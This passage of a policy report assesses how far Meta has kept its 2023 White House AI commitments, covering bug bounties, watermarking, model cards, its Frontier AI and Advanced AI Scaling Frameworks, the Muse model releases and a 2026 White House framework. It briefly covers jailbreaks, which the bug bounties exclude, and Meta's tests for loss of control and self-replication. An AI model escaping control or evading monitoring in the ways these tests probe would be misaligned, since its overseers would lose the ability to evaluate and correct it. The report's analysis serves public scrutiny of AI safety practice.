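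The bounty may not do much for safety. Transformer reported that the programmes at Meta, Google and Microsoft excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and ways of getting a model to help with misuse. Someone who found a prompt that made Llama explain how to build a weapon could report it to Meta but would earn nothing through the bounty. Stein-Perlman thought the programmes technically met the commitment, because its language was vague enough to allow a bounty that leaves out many problems with models. He is right about the language, but the excluded flaws are the ones that distinguish an AI model from ordinary software.

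### Watermarks and the Llama 3.3 model card

Meta received all four points for marking AI content. Wang and colleagues cited AudioSeal, a Meta watermark that lets a detector pick out the AI-generated parts of a recording, and the visible marks on realistic images from Meta's own tools. Meta had also worked on standards for provenance data through the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations.

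The fourth point was for a tool to check whether content came from the company's system. The researchers gave Meta the point because it "mentions building tools" to identify markers at scale. This was more lenient than their scoring on weights, where a planned insider-threat programme earned no point. Meta was one of 14 companies, out of 16, that received full marks here, many because they had no sound or pictures to mark.

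A zero comes closest to proving a failure in public reporting, because the sixth commitment is a promise to publish. Wang and colleagues based Meta's score mainly on the model card for Llama 3.3. The card gives the model's test results, limitations, intended uses and prohibited uses. It also describes safety evaluations covering cyberattacks, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM, by contrast, all lost the point for safety evaluations because they had reported nothing on those weapons.

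Meta lost two points because the card did not discuss fairness and bias, which the commitment names as examples of the social risks a report should cover, and because it explained how Meta had carried out adversarial testing but omitted the results. Grant Fergusson of EPIC had complained to Transformer that, across the industry, outsiders knew neither the results of companies' red-teaming nor exactly what they were testing for. Omitting the results is particularly unhelpful for an open-weight model, because developers could use them to see where the model was weak and add their own safeguards.

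### Points for research and public benefit

The last two commitments are so broad that the scores depend heavily on what Wang and colleagues chose to accept. Meta received three of the four points for research on social risks. It had published safety research and tools for developers, issued a privacy guide for generative AI, and worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children against child sexual abuse material. The researchers awarded the point for protecting children even though they noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there. They gave credit for helpful steps without deducting points for conduct that worked against the commitments, and they questioned whether commitments this vague mean much.

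Only Google and Inflection earned the fourth point. Meta missed it because the company had described its safety tools but not the authority or resources of its trust and safety team.

Meta scored two out of three for public benefit. It missed the point for helping people understand AI, which no company received. Meta had organised a forum where randomly chosen members of the public gave their views on how chatbots should behave, but the researchers decided that collecting opinions was different from helping people understand AI.

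Both points Meta earned on the eighth commitment rest on pages from 2022, before the commitments existed. One describes a partnership with Carnegie Mellon University on climate change, and the other a free deep learning course Meta built with Georgia Tech. The researchers had limited their automated search to material from 2023 onward. The eighth commitment doesn't require new projects, so older ones can count if Meta kept supporting them, but a page from 2022 can't show that it did. Without these two points, Meta's total would fall to 18, or 60%. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify whether the commitments had changed what the companies did.

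## Do the commitments still bind Meta, and has it kept them since 2025?

Nothing has formally ended the commitments, so Meta's July 2023 promise still stands, though nobody can enforce it. Meta's practice has changed a good deal since the end of 2024, the last date covered by Wang and colleagues' scores. The company now has written rules for deciding whether to release a model, and it withholds the weights of its newest models.

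### When do the commitments expire?

In the White House text, the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...". Because this is only a statement of intention, a company can change its mind at any time. The clause also leaves open whose regulations count, and whether they must cover all eight commitments or only some.

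President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. This did not cancel the commitments, which the companies had made three months before Biden signed the order. Congress could have ended them by passing a law on the same issues, but by early December 2026 it had passed none on frontier AI.

Laws in California and the European Union now address some of what the commitments cover. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework, describe how they secure unreleased weights, and report on each new model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to test them for safety.

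Meta could argue that these laws have replaced the commitments on red-teaming, weights and public reporting, but it would gain little, because legal duties would take the place of its promises. The argument also fails for the promises to give priority to research on bias and to support work on climate change and cancer, because neither law requires anything similar. The White House also described the commitments as a step towards American legislation, so "regulations" most naturally means a federal law.

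For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, published between Trump's election and his inauguration, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would stick to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent more general statements, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article includes no answer from Meta.

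That is weak evidence about Meta's intentions, since the article includes no answer from Google or Apple either. Commitments without a monitor depend heavily on government pressure on companies to disclose what they are doing, and Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that he expected the new administration to apply much less of it.

### How Meta decides whether to release a model

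In its October 2023 answer, Meta named no capability that would make it withhold a model. It named such capabilities on 3 February 2025 in its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), which it linked to separate international pledges it had signed in May 2024. Version 1.1 of the framework covers catastrophes involving cyberattacks and those involving chemical and biological weapons.

Meta works backward from catastrophes to "threat scenarios", each an essential part of the path to one, such as a fully automated break-in at a company with excellent security. It lists the abilities a model would need for the scenario and tests for them. If the model has them all, further tests check whether it would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that the attacker could not carry it out without the model. A model that speeds up several steps but still leaves the attacker unable to complete an essential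 one provides "uplift", which is less serious.

In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with a second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version added loss of control as a third kind of catastrophe and changed the tests and their consequences.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Continue only with sufficient safeguards. |
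| High | The model gives significant uplift. Do not release. | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario. Release only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. |
| Moderate | No significant uplift. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute. Release. |

The new version covers more models and sounds more permissive about what happens to them. The second change is smaller than the labels make it seem, because the 2025 version already let Meta release a "high" model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta could also reconsider a "critical" rating. It would pause, look for other barriers to the catastrophe, and, if it found any, add new scenarios to the framework and assess the model again.

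Neither version sets a numerical limit. In 2025 Meta said that evaluation science was not robust enough to measure uplift definitively, so senior staff would make the final assessment. Since April 2026, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides whether to release a model. This at least makes clear who is responsible, but both work for the company that wants to release it.

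The framework goes further than the first commitment by tying test results to a decision about release. But it is narrower, because the commitment covers catastrophes and also social harms such as bias, which Meta handles through other processes.

The framework is looser than the third commitment in places. For a moderate-risk model, Meta says only that security "will depend on" how it plans to release the model, while the commitment covers all unreleased weights within its scope. At the critical level, Meta promises to prevent theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but the White House text has no exception for cost.

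### The dispute over the baseline

Critics noticed a loophole within days. Meta measured uplift against what people could already obtain, and *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post about the document, pointed out that this included existing AI models. Meta could therefore release a dangerous model if another company had already released an equally dangerous one. The post also noted that Meta gave no details of its risk assessments.

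The loophole follows from the marginal-risk argument that Meta had made to the NTIA. It is a particular problem for open weights because a published model stays available permanently and becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. Each release in a series could add little risk while the total kept growing.

The April 2026 version partly closes this gap. Meta now asks whether people could bring about the outcome with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". A catastrophic outcome can therefore still count as new even if a rival's chatbot could already help someone cause it. This is a real improvement, whether or not Meta was responding to its critics.

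Aidan O'Gara, commenting on the post, was glad that Meta's commitment was stronger than he had expected, but suspected that there was no real difference between "high" and "critical". The new version distinguishes them better because "critical" now includes dangers that arise during development, before anyone outside Meta can use the model.

### From Llama 4 to Muse

Meta has released two main families of language models since the start of 2025. It released Llama 4 openly, as it had done with earlier models, but most of the Muse models, from a reorganised AI division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, were closed at first.

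| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Open |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Undecided at release |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Undecided at release |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open |

*Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics processor. Zuckerberg published an essay alongside the model, warning against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI, according to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026).

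Meta's best models have not followed that principle as closely. When Muse Wonder appeared, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) described a split by size, with a small model open and the flagship closed. Three days later Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026) shows that it is a version of a model Meta already had. By then Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. The split now seems to be by age as much as size, with Meta keeping its newest model closed and publishing an older one.

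The scope clause still limits the model-specific commitments to models beyond the frontier of July 2023. It excluded Llama 2, but the larger Muse models are far beyond that frontier, so the commitments apply to them.

Closed release also makes the third commitment matter more. With Llama, Meta's duty to guard the weights ended at publication, but it has to protect a closed model's weights for as long as the model is worth stealing. If those weights leaked, Meta would also lose the ability to filter requests and close accounts, which it never had with Llama. Meta has promised to include an overview of its weight security in the safety report for each frontier model. This addresses the lack of disclosure that led to its zero in the scores for 2024, but it doesn't provide an outside check.

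### What Meta published about safety

Meta published a model card for Llama 4. The card describes tests of whether the model would help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child exploitation, but it gives conclusions from these tests rather than scores.

Meta scored 31 out of 100 for Llama 4 in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 60 in 2024. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile the index to assess what developers disclose. They had changed the questions, adding some on how companies acquire data, use their customers' data and monitor their models, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Meta's score fell further than the average, which dropped from 58 to about 40.

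Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* shows that Meta lost many points on the first 27 questions, which concern data, labour, computing and energy, and where it scored seven. Meta disclosed nothing about whom it licensed data from, what it paid the people who prepared data, or how it filtered the data it collected.

A few of the zeros are strict. Meta got no point for energy because it reported power in watts, which measure the rate of use and not the total. But it also published the number of processor-hours, so a reader can estimate the total:

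$$7.38\times10^{6}\ \text{hours}\times700\ \text{watts}\approx5.2\ \text{gigawatt-hours}.$$

That excuse doesn't apply to the zeros on training data. But the sixth commitment calls for reports on a model's abilities, limits and safety, and doesn't mention training data or energy, so these zeros don't breach it. The index is better evidence that Meta had become less open than that it had broken its promise.

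Meta disclosed more about safety with Muse Spark. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta promised reports covering its test results, its reasons for releasing a model and the limitations it had not yet fixed. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta tested the model before and after adding safeguards, judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within the Meta AI assistant, and concluded that the model lacked the autonomy needed to escape control.

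Those loss-of-control tests go beyond what Meta had shown by 2024, when it confirmed that it had no specific test for self-replication. But its framework's two loss-of-control outcomes are losing the ability to evaluate a model before release and losing the ability to monitor it in use. Self-replication, which the first commitment names, is not one of them.

Muse Spark 1.1 was a harder test of the framework. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) records that the model reached the "high" risk level before safeguards, although its loss-of-control risk stayed at "moderate or lower". Meta added several layers of safeguards, judged that they reduced every risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model. This is how the April 2026 rules are supposed to work, and Meta deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome finding about its own product.

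The same reasoning is much weaker for open weights, because Meta can't filter or monitor what people do with downloaded copies. Muse Spark Open comes from version 1.2, the successor to the model that had reached "high". If version 1.2 was at least as capable, which seems likely, then much of the reduction in risk had to come from safeguards that users can remove.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) addresses this only briefly. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be open, and said the model met the release thresholds under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The announcement does not explain how that framework differs from April's. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

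The sixth commitment sets no deadline, so a late report doesn't necessarily breach it. But in its April framework, Meta had promised reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" for both open and closed models. A delay matters more for an open model, because Meta can't recall the model if outsiders find a mistake in the evaluation.

### The White House framework of August 2026

Trump's administration has since made its own voluntary arrangement with AI companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework under which developers would submit certain models to the government up to 30 days before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta attended a meeting in Washington on 4 August to review the draft, along with Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller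 companies. In June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models. Attending the meeting was a step towards doing so, but it did not commit Meta to anything.

The White House decided not to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Wang and colleagues could score companies against the 2023 commitments because those were public, but nobody outside the process can score companies against this framework.

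The new framework does not trigger the duration clause either, because the order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or approval requirement. But "voluntary" may understate the pressure. Forlini also reported that in June the government had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company strengthened their security.

The framework reportedly covers the cyber abilities of closed, "state-of-the-art" models and leaves out open-weight ones. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests open-weight models were left out because reviewing safeguards means little if anyone can remove them after downloading the model, and because the administration wants American companies to publish more open models to compete with China's.

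The first reason is a poor one. If safeguards can be removed, that is a reason to test what a model can do without them before publication, while the developer can still withhold the weights. The second is a real policy choice, but it favours releases that nobody can reverse. European law takes a different approach. The AI Act exempts genuinely open models from some paperwork, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the exemption does not cover frontier models.

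Under the reported terms, Meta could submit Muse Wonder for government testing while that model remained closed, but the scheme would not cover Muse Spark Open. The first commitment has no exception for open models and still calls for Meta to have outside experts test both.
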